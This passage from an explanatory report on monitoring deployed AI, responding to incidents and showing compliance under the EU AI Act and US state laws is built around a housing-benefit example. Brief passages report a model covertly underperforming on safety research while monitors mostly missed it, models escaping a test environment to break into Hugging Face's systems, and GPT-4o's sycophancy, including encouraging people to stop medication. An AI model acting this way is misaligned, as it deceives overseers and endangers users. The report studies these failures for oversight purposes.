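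Some comparisons need sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers and deployers, as an exception, to process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must use safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and delete the data afterwards.

### Appeals and user reports

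The agency already records successful appeals, so using them as evidence takes little extra work. If 30% of wrongly refused households appeal and win, as assumed earlier, the agency would see about six successful appeals a week, rising to almost nine when the error rate rises to 15%. A control chart of successful appeals would signal this increase after about ten weeks on average, plus the eight weeks that each appeal takes to decide. That is only slightly slower than an audit of 50 refusals a week. But the chart might never signal if the newly affected households rarely appeal, perhaps because they work two jobs and have no time.

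*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to use complaints. People report their experiences with a particular system, and an administrator combines the reports, looks for patterns and acts on them. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a charity. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way. Officials compare how often people report a condition with how often it normally occurs, and investigate if the reports are unusually common.

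User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that complaints about this fault spread easily on social media because it affected many people and produced funny or shocking screenshots. If a system misread someone's payslip, a report of the error would be much less likely to spread this way.

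Complaints are also a poor measure of how common a problem is. There could be thirty complaints about wrong income figures whether 30 households are affected or 3,000. Workshop participants told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The agency could make reporting easier by putting a link in each refusal letter and letting welfare advisers report on behalf of their clients. It should then use audits to find out how common the reported faults are.

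### Automated review of conversations

If the housing agency added a chatbot, staff could not read every conversation. A second language model could check them for possible problems, such as incorrect advice about deadlines. Anthropic's Clio instead groups a batch of conversations by similarity and has the company's model Claude label the groups, which can reveal uses that nobody expected. Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot definitively establish what users intended.

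Automated reviewers produce many false alarms when serious faults are rare. Suppose the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a month, of which 200 contain harmful advice. The reviewing model flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the others. Staff receive 1,150 flagged conversations, but only 160 (14%) are harmful. The other 40 harmful conversations go unnoticed. Checking 300 unflagged conversations at random would have about an even chance of missing all 40. The agency could instead add conversations with known faults and count how many the reviewer catches, as it could with human reviewers.

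A monitor can also miss behaviour that looks like honest failure. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without saying so. The company's monitors mostly missed this.

### Late, missing and distorted answers

All of these methods require knowing whether a decision was right. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who describe the correct answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and will never learn whether someone it rejected would have repaid.

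When answers arrive late, the agency should group them by the date of the original decision. If the vendor repairs the payslip fault on 1 March, households will still be winning appeals in April over refusals from February. An agency that counted appeals by the month they succeeded might conclude that the repair had failed.

Missing data on whether decisions were correct can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applications it refuses in total, and 300 of those errors are overturned on appeal. If the agency treats all other refusals as correct, it will calculate an error rate of 3% instead of 10%. If the vendor then trains a new version of the system on those records, the training data will label 700 wrong refusals as correct.

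The system's decisions can also change the data that people use to judge it. If the agency investigated only the claims its software chose as possible fraud, it would find fraud only among those claims, and the results would seem to confirm the software's choices. The agency could reserve some investigations for claims chosen at random, which would show how much fraud the software missed.

When an agency acts on a correct warning, the warning can later look like a false alarm. If software warns that a tenant is about to fall into arrears and an officer arranges help in time, the records contain a warning but no arrears. The agency could measure the software's accuracy by withholding help from a random group, but that would be hard to justify when people might lose their homes. It might instead have to record what help each tenant received and accept a less certain result.

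### Updates and closed products

A vendor's update can make months of monitoring data outdated. If 10% of refusals are wrong for three weeks and an update raises the figure to 30% in the fourth week, the month's average is 15%, which looks like a modest problem. The agency should record the software version with every decision and report each version separately.

It can also run a fixed set of 200 past claims with known answers through the system every night. A changed decision would reveal an unannounced update by the next morning, though a system built on a language model may give different answers even without an update. The 200 claims cannot show how the system handles new kinds of claimant, so they do not replace the audits.

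Deployers often cannot see how a product reaches its answers. One workshop participant said "we just don't have visibility" into how outside suppliers would use the organisation's data. Rao and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the model's training data, and the team without them failed.

An expert can detect a wrong refusal by comparing the decision with the household's documents, so the housing agency does not need that much access for this. Finding the cause takes more information, so the agency's contract could require the system to save the income figure it extracted from each payslip and the rule it applied. If the extracted figure is wrong, the fault is in the document reader. Otherwise, it is probably in the eligibility rules.

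Even an organisation's own managers cannot see some of its AI use. Employees who have access to an approved AI tool may still use another service through a personal account. If a housing officer pasted a claimant's letter into such a service for a summary, the agency's logs would have no record of it.

### Privacy

Monitoring a benefit system means keeping and reading payslips, leases and letters about people's private lives. Removing names may not protect their privacy, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them. Summaries protect privacy better but make individual faults harder to find. For example, an agency that kept only monthly totals could not tell which payslips the system had misread.

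The housing agency could limit the risk by doing its audits on its own premises and restricting the files to the experts who need them. It could then send the vendor a description of the fault and a few invented payslips that reproduce it. This would take more work than sending real files, but the vendor rarely needs to know which tenants missed rent.

### What monitoring has found

Hospitals saw a severe example of drift during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched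 the model off in April 2020.

Counting alerts was enough to show that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Doctors would have needed to check a sample of the cases to find out.

Evidence on medical devices comes mostly from regulators' records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. So manufacturers and regulators do act on faults that emerge after launch. But the other 890 devices may also have had faults, since someone has to notice a fault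 before it can lead to a recall.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied the FDA's database of adverse events and concluded that it was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. A hospital can easily report that a pump has stopped, but it is much harder to report that software has gradually become worse at reading scans from one group of patients, because each missed diagnosis may look like an ordinary mistake.

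Outsiders can sometimes find faults without access to a company's records. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* described a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported that 14% of the chatbots' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

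NPR also reported the companies' responses. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said the web interface gave comparable results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Outsiders can run a test like this because anyone can question a public chatbot and compare its answers with official voting information. Such a test cannot show how many voters have asked similar questions or acted on a wrong answer. A charity could not test the housing system this way unless the agency let it submit trial claims.

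These cases show that monitoring can find real faults. None includes a comparison with similar organisations that did not monitor their systems, so the cases cannot show how much harm monitoring prevents.

### Duties under Articles 26 and 72

The EU's AI Act gives deployers and providers separate monitoring duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended law, including both sets of duties. Under Article 26, the housing agency must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions and, where relevant, inform the vendor about its performance. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the agency has reason to think that the system may create certain serious risks even when used correctly, it must suspend the system and notify the vendor and regulator.

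The agency must keep the automatic logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short. With an audit of 50 refusals a week and the usual limit, there is nearly a one in five chance that a rise in errors will take more than six months to produce a signal. By then, an agency that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the logs from the first affected decisions.

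Article 72 requires the vendor to have a documented monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The vendor must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life and check that the product still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also examine how the product interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The article does not specify a sample size, an error limit or how often to measure.

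It also does not guarantee that the vendor gets the data it needs from the agency. The vendor must analyse relevant data that deployers "may" provide, but the agency has to inform the vendor only "where relevant". A vendor could follow its plan and still never see the successful appeals that would reveal the payslip fault. The contract should therefore specify which results the agency will share and how often.

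Sources conflict on when Article 72 begins to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, it began to apply on 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. A&O Shearman says the full regime for high-risk systems did not start on that date.

The amended text supports both statements. The European Union postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 26 is in Section 3, so it applies to Annex III systems, including the housing system, from 2 December 2027. Article 72 is in a later chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. The requirements the vendor must check are in Section 2, which is also postponed.

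Article 72 therefore probably applies to providers of Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to providers of high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service have the longer transition periods described earlier. This reading follows from how the provisions fit together, but the amended law does not state it directly, and a court could disagree.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this template with guidance that includes a voluntary one, partly to let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must publish the guidance by 2 September 2027. If the housing vendor waited until then, it would have only three months to write its plan and negotiate access to the agency's audit results and appeals.

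## Responding to incidents and failures

When an audit shows that wrong refusals have increased, households benefit only if the agency acts. The agency has to confirm that the increase is real, contain the harm, correct the affected cases and, where the law requires it, report the incident. It then has to find the cause, update its impact assessment and tests, and decide whether the system can return to normal use. These steps overlap, because the agency often has to contain the harm before anyone knows the cause.

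### Deciding in advance when to act

The agency should decide before launch which results trigger which action, as with the pass mark for testing, so that a manager cannot dismiss a bad week as chance. The table applies assumed thresholds to the weekly audit of 50 refusals from the monitoring example, in which about five are normally wrong.

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 11 of the 50 refusals are wrong | Check 50 more refusals from each at-risk group within three days | Head of the audit team |
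| 12 or more are wrong, or the extra checks find a fault | Officers take over the affected claims the same day | Head of claims |
| Nobody can tell which claims are affected | Hold all refusal letters until an officer has reviewed them | Head of claims |
| A wrongly refused family faces eviction | Pay the family at once and search for similar cases | Any senior officer |

The last trigger is a single case because an average would hide it.

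Acting on a weak signal can be worthwhile. Having officers decide a week's claims from people with two employers would cost about €900. If the payslip fault is behind the increase, this would prevent about 16 wrong refusals, which would cost households €31,000. The precaution is therefore worth its cost even if there is only a 5% chance that the fault is the cause.

The people in the last column need the power to act without asking permission, a deputy for weekends, and a technical way to stop the letters without relying on the vendor. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, model providers must similarly define who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give those people enough resources, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). In the housing agency,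 the head of claims could own the risk and the audit team could monitor it. Senior management would oversee both, and internal auditors would check whether anyone had acted on past signals.

### Containing the rise in wrong refusals

In the monitoring example, more claimants took second jobs, and the payslip fault raised the share of refusals that were wrong from 10% to 15%. To confirm the cause, the agency should first rule out a change in the audit itself, such as a new expert who reads the benefit rules more strictly. It can then check 50 refusals of people with two employers. If about 28 are wrong, as calculated earlier, it has found the fault.

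Rolling back the software would not help, because the fault has been there since launch. The table compares the other options, using the earlier assumptions about officers' speed and accuracy.

| Response | Officers needed | Wrong refusals a week |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | 0 | 29 |
| Officers review every refusal | 1 | 17 |
| Officers decide claims from people with two employers | 1 | 13 |
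| Stop the system and have officers decide everything (stronger record) | 10 | 8 |
| Stop the system and have officers decide everything (weaker record) | 10 | 29 |

Once the agency knows which claims are affected, restricting the system is better than reviewing every refusal. Stopping the system completely would require ten officers and might not prevent any wrong refusals.

### Reopening past cases

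Containment does not help households that the system has already refused. The agency might reopen only the cases decided since the increase began, but the fault is older than that. Suppose the system ran for a year before second jobs became more common, the agency took another 16 weeks to notice, and the system refused 18% of claims from people with two employers throughout. Reopening only the cases from those 16 weeks would leave out the first year's refusals.

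| Period | Refusals of people with two employers | Wrong because of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 720 | 400 |
| Next 16 weeks | About 500 | About 280 |
| Total | About 1,220 | About 680 |

Going back only 16 weeks would miss 400 households. At €60 a case, checking all 1,220 refusals would cost about €73,000, while the wrongly refused households have lost about €1.36 million. The agency should contact them itself, since many will not know they have anything to appeal. It should start with those who have reported rent arrears, because a payment may still save their homes.

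### Finding the cause and resuming

The agency should save the affected version of the software, its logs and a sample of the misread payslips before the vendor repairs anything. Otherwise, nobody may be able to work out why the fault occurred or whether the repair fixed it.

The agency also has to ask why its controls let the fault grow. It might have treated the number of claimants with two employers as fixed in its impact assessment. It should now record that number, lower the threshold for action if it rises, and add these claimants' claims to the test that every new version must pass.

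To decide whether to resume, the agency could have experts check 300 new claims from people with two employers. If the repaired system misreads none of their payslips, the fault probably affects no more than about 1% of such claims, compared with 10% before. The check would use less than two weeks' worth of claims and cost about €18,000. Someone other than the project manager should approve the restart.

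### OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, users complained about an update that made GPT-4o flattering, but the update had passed OpenAI's tests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that before the launch, the company ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, ran safety tests, had experts talk to the model, and tried it with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version.

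Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company chose the good results over the experts' impressions and launched the update.

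The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

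OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also used such ratings as a measure of success, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to experts' hands-on checks. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. OpenAI published this account a week after the rollout, before it could show whether these measures worked.

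OpenAI responded quickly mainly because the old version was ready to use. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a very large number of people. OpenAI did not describe any attempt to find users who had acted on bad advice. Finding them would have been much harder than finding households in a benefit agency's records.

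### Waymo recalls its school bus software

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, took longer to fix a less common fault. In 2025, some of its cars stopped or slowed for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove past while the buses' stop signs were still out. The dates come mainly from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

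| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue an urgent repair | 38 |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair on all affected cars | 44–56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
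| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 cars | 79 |

Waymo's cars are designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. In some cases, the software then classified the car as blocking a school bus, and the car drove on. There were no collisions, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, while it was still installing the repair.

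The 38 days before the decision to repair the cars overstate how slowly Waymo acted, because the company only later identified the September case as the first. Its monitoring had picked up the case, and in October its engineers noticed such events becoming more frequent and found the cause. But the chronology lists no restriction on driving near schools while Waymo prepared the repair. The Austin school district later asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure the cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

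That would have been a limited measure, like having officers decide only the claims the housing system handles badly. Stopping the whole fleet would have been harder to justify. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, moving all its passengers to cars with human drivers might have caused more injuries than it prevented.

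The problem continued after the repair, with the school district reporting at least three more cases after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US accident investigators' preliminary report, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. The investigators had not determined the cause by March 2026, but the software repair could not have been enough on its own in this case, because a person had given the car the wrong answer.

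### What Article 73 requires

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The latest deadlines for reporting run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

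| Type of incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement across several EU countries, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The housing agency can at first contain the harm without changing the software by sending claims to officers. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

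It is unclear whether the payslip fault would count as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require reports of rights breaches only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", but sets no numerical threshold. One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. Having two employers is not a protected characteristic, but the case for reporting would be stronger if most affected claimants were women or migrants. A serious psychological illness after an eviction could also count as harm to health.

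Under the draft, deployers are to inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

The Commission was supposed to issue the final guidance by 2 August 2025. It published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Later that month, it still listed the guidance as under preparation. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. Article 73, like Article 72, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended law that Osborne Clarke reproduces. But the rules that classify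 systems as high-risk are postponed, so the housing vendor probably does not have to report incidents before 2 December 2027.

Article 73 would probably have covered neither the ChatGPT update nor Waymo's cars. A general chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, though providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to the draft guidance, AI in motor vehicles falls under the vehicle industry's own rules.

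### Why organisations delay

An organisation that has replaced its staff with software may have nobody to do the work while the software is off. If the housing agency had moved its ten officers to other jobs, stopping the system would leave almost 2,000 claims a week undecided. The agency could keep one or two officers trained to take over part of the work, and practise the handover once a year. It could then stop a faulty system and still decide some claims.

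Money can also discourage an agency from looking for past mistakes. Reopening the 1,220 cases would cost the housing agency €73,000 in staff time, and the agency might have to pay households up to €1.36 million. If it said nothing and only 5% of the 680 households claimed, it would pay about €68,000. An agency that considered only its own budget would stay silent, so the duty to reopen cases should not depend on the head of claims being willing to exceed the budget.

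A report may also give claimants' lawyers evidence against the company that filed it. Since July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, as A&O Shearman explains. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to reduce companies' fear of this for general-purpose models by stating in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure some companies, but the reported facts could still damage their case in court.

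### How many incidents go unreported

A count of reports leaves out incidents that nobody reported, and it may rise as an organisation becomes safer if staff become more willing to admit mistakes. The best check on the count is an independent source. In Austin, the school district's bus cameras recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses between August and early December, according to Good Morning America's *Waymo issue voluntary software recall after close calls*. That figure is not directly comparable with the company's 12 citations, which covered only one fault and only cases that led to a fine. But without the cameras, the public would have depended much more on Waymo for the number.

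The regulator also learned of the problem from outside the company. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that the agency opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident.

The housing agency could estimate its under-reporting by auditing old cases. Suppose experts review 400 of them and find 40 wrong refusals, only four of which staff had recorded as incidents. That would suggest the agency records about 10% of its errors, although four cases are too few for a precise estimate.

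For the most capable models, regulators have no equivalent of the bus cameras. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the public and the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

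*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The questions suggest that the reports the Commission already had did not give it a full count, though they do not prove that either company had hidden anything. Civil society groups and researchers also wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the means to verify those declarations.

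## Showing compliance to regulators and courts

If a regulator investigates the housing agency, or a household sues it, the agency will have to show what it knew about the system and what it did. The legal effect of its assessments, tests and audits determines how much they help.

The law requires some records, so an agency that lacks a required assessment has broken the law even if all its decisions were correct. Other records are evidence of reasonable care, which a judge weighs with the rest of the evidence. A law can also attach a fixed benefit to a record, such as a rebuttable presumption or a defence. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the organisation met its duty until the other side proves otherwise. Under a defence, the organisation defeats the claim by proving that it met certain conditions.

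Suppose a household sues over a refusal caused by the payslip fault. If the agency's assessment is only evidence, the household's lawyer can point out that it never mentioned people with two employers, and the judge decides how much that omission matters. If the assessment creates a presumption of compliance, the household has to overcome it, probably without seeing the software.

### Duties and presumptions in the EU

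Article 27 of the AI Act requires completing a fundamental rights impact assessment and sending the results to the market surveillance authority. The European Commission plans to offer the official template as an automated online tool. Sending the results does not create a presumption that the assessment was good.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter in two ways. A data protection impact assessment must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not require. If a high risk remains after the planned measures, the agency must also consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply, can take six more in complex cases, and can ban the processing. Even if the agency reuses text from one assessment in the other, it still answers to two authorities.

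The AI Act's presumption of conformity mainly helps providers whose systems follow harmonised standards. The European Parliament explains that it applies only to standards published in the EU's Official Journal, and only to the requirements each standard covers. A vendor that followed the quality management standard, the only one to appear by October 2026, would have procedures for testing its product and handling complaints, but the presumption would not cover whether the software reads payslips correctly. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It recommends a code of practice instead, which carries no presumption.

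### Colorado drops its reward

Colorado's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) would have given organisations a strong reason to document their risk programmes. The law required them to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Courts would have presumed reasonable care if a deployer ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year and met several other duties. The law also had a defence for organisations that followed a recognised risk framework and took specified steps to discover and correct violations. A presentation to the New Mexico Legislature listed the criticism that the law relied too heavily on self-assessment.

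In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect on 30 June, Colorado replaced it with one that drops both the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as described in ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology and explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can then correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Vendors and deployers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. Compliance is expressly not a defence under any other law, but complete records might still be useful evidence in a discrimination case. The law also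 voids contract terms that indemnify a vendor or deployer for its own discrimination.

A vendor selling the housing system in Colorado would be covered. The agency might not be, because the law defines a deployer as a person "doing business" in the state, and a court could decide that paying housing benefit is not business.

Some details are unsettled. The state's attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January and took comments on a draft until 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Crenshaw also objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on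 "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind future enforcement. A lawsuit by x.AI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### Texas and California

Texas rewards a documented risk programme by offering a defence against liability. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant is not liable for a violation it discovers through testing. It is also not liable for one it discovers through internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. This defence is separate from the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which every defendant receives whether or not it has assessed anything. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but federal opposition to differing state laws makes its future uncertain,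 according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

Unlike Colorado's repealed defence, this one does not expressly require the defendant to correct the violation, though a court might still expect a correction. The defence would rarely matter for unintended errors like the housing agency's payslip fault, because Texas bans discrimination by AI only when it is intentional.

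Businesses covered by the risk assessment rules in California's privacy regulations had to begin complying by 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). By 1 April 2028, they must send the regulator a summary and an attestation that they completed the assessments. Separate requirements for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions apply from 1 January 2027. These rules do not apply to public agencies.

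California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim, along with the quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results. The compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) overstates the protection this gives employers when it summarises the rules as "anti-bias testing as defense". In 2026 the state also enacted SB 947, which restricts employers' use of automated systems in decisions such as dismissals, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

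| Law | Records required | Fixed legal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Impact assessment for some deployers; logs and monitoring | Presumption for systems that conform to published harmonised standards |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Three years of compliance records; no impact assessment | None |
| Texas | None routinely, but the attorney general can demand documents after a complaint | Presumption of care for everyone; defence for violations found by testing or a recognised review process |
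| California privacy rules | Risk assessment, summary and attestation | None |
| California employment rules | Four years of records | None, but testing counts as evidence |

### The housing agency's file

The Texas law has a useful list of what a regulator might want, including the system's purpose, its data, performance measures, known limitations and a description of monitoring after deployment. A thorough regulator would probably ask the housing agency for the following.

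| Record | What the regulator could check |
|---|---|
| Both impact assessments, with dates and signatures | Did the agency consider wrong refusals before it bought the system? |
| The vendor's instructions and list of known limitations | Did the agency use the system as intended? |
| The test plan, pass mark and results for each group | Did the agency choose the pass mark before it saw the results? |
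| Weekly audits and automatic logs, by software version | Did errors increase, and after which update? |
| Reviewers' training records and results on seeded errors | Do reviewers catch mistakes? |
| Refusal letters, complaints and appeals | Could households find out why they lost and challenge it? |
| Incident reports and decisions to continue or suspend | Who knew about a fault, and what did they do? |

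Suppose the agency can produce all of this. Its assessment identified wrong refusals as a risk. The test found that 10% of refusals were wrong, under the 12% limit for passing. The control chart has never shown a rise, because the rate has stayed at 10%. Every letter explains how to appeal, and the agency answers complaints on time.

Everything in the file is true, and the system still wrongly refuses 1,000 households a year, costing them €2 million. None of the laws in the earlier table sets a maximum share of wrong refusals. A regulator who only checked that each document was present would find nothing missing. To find the problem, the regulator would have to ask why the agency chose 12%, and whether its officers had made fewer mistakes.

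### Cases about missing or poor assessments

In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found South Wales Police's impact assessment for live facial recognition inadequate. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had sued after police used the technology near him in Cardiff. The court held that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The data protection impact assessment had assumed that the technology did not breach the right to private life, so it failed to assess the risks properly or plan measures against them.

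The force also lost because it had never checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the court held that a public body has to satisfy itself that its software is not biased and cannot leave this to its supplier. The housing agency could lose for the same reason if it relied on its vendor's assurances.

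Assessments played a smaller part in the Dutch case on SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The main reason was that the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check them. The government had carried out a data protection assessment for the legislation but not for each project, and the court was not persuaded that this was enough.

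The US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid without relying on any AI statute. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff had confronted innocent customers after false matches. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test the technology's accuracy before using it or to monitor false matches afterwards, and treated these failures as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable care. Rite Aid settled in December 2023, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so no court ruled on the allegations.

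### Paperwork in place of safety

Russo Botero and Scott warn that the EU's self-assessments could encourage a "tick box culture". Some evidence suggests that courts can contribute to this. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied about 1,000 US federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of policies and complaint procedures as a sign that an employer had treated people fairly, often without examining whether the procedures worked. AI records may differ from personnel policies, and the South Wales judges did examine more than whether the document existed. But a presumption encourages this kind of deference because it gives the court a starting assumption.

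One option is to have an outsider check compliance. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that California enacted a law on independent verification organisations in September 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a state agency designates expert auditors, who can check whether an AI system complies with state law or assess it against an advanced safety standard. An article on the California State Senate website describes the review system as voluntary. Lawmakers also passed a bill to create a registry of AI auditors.

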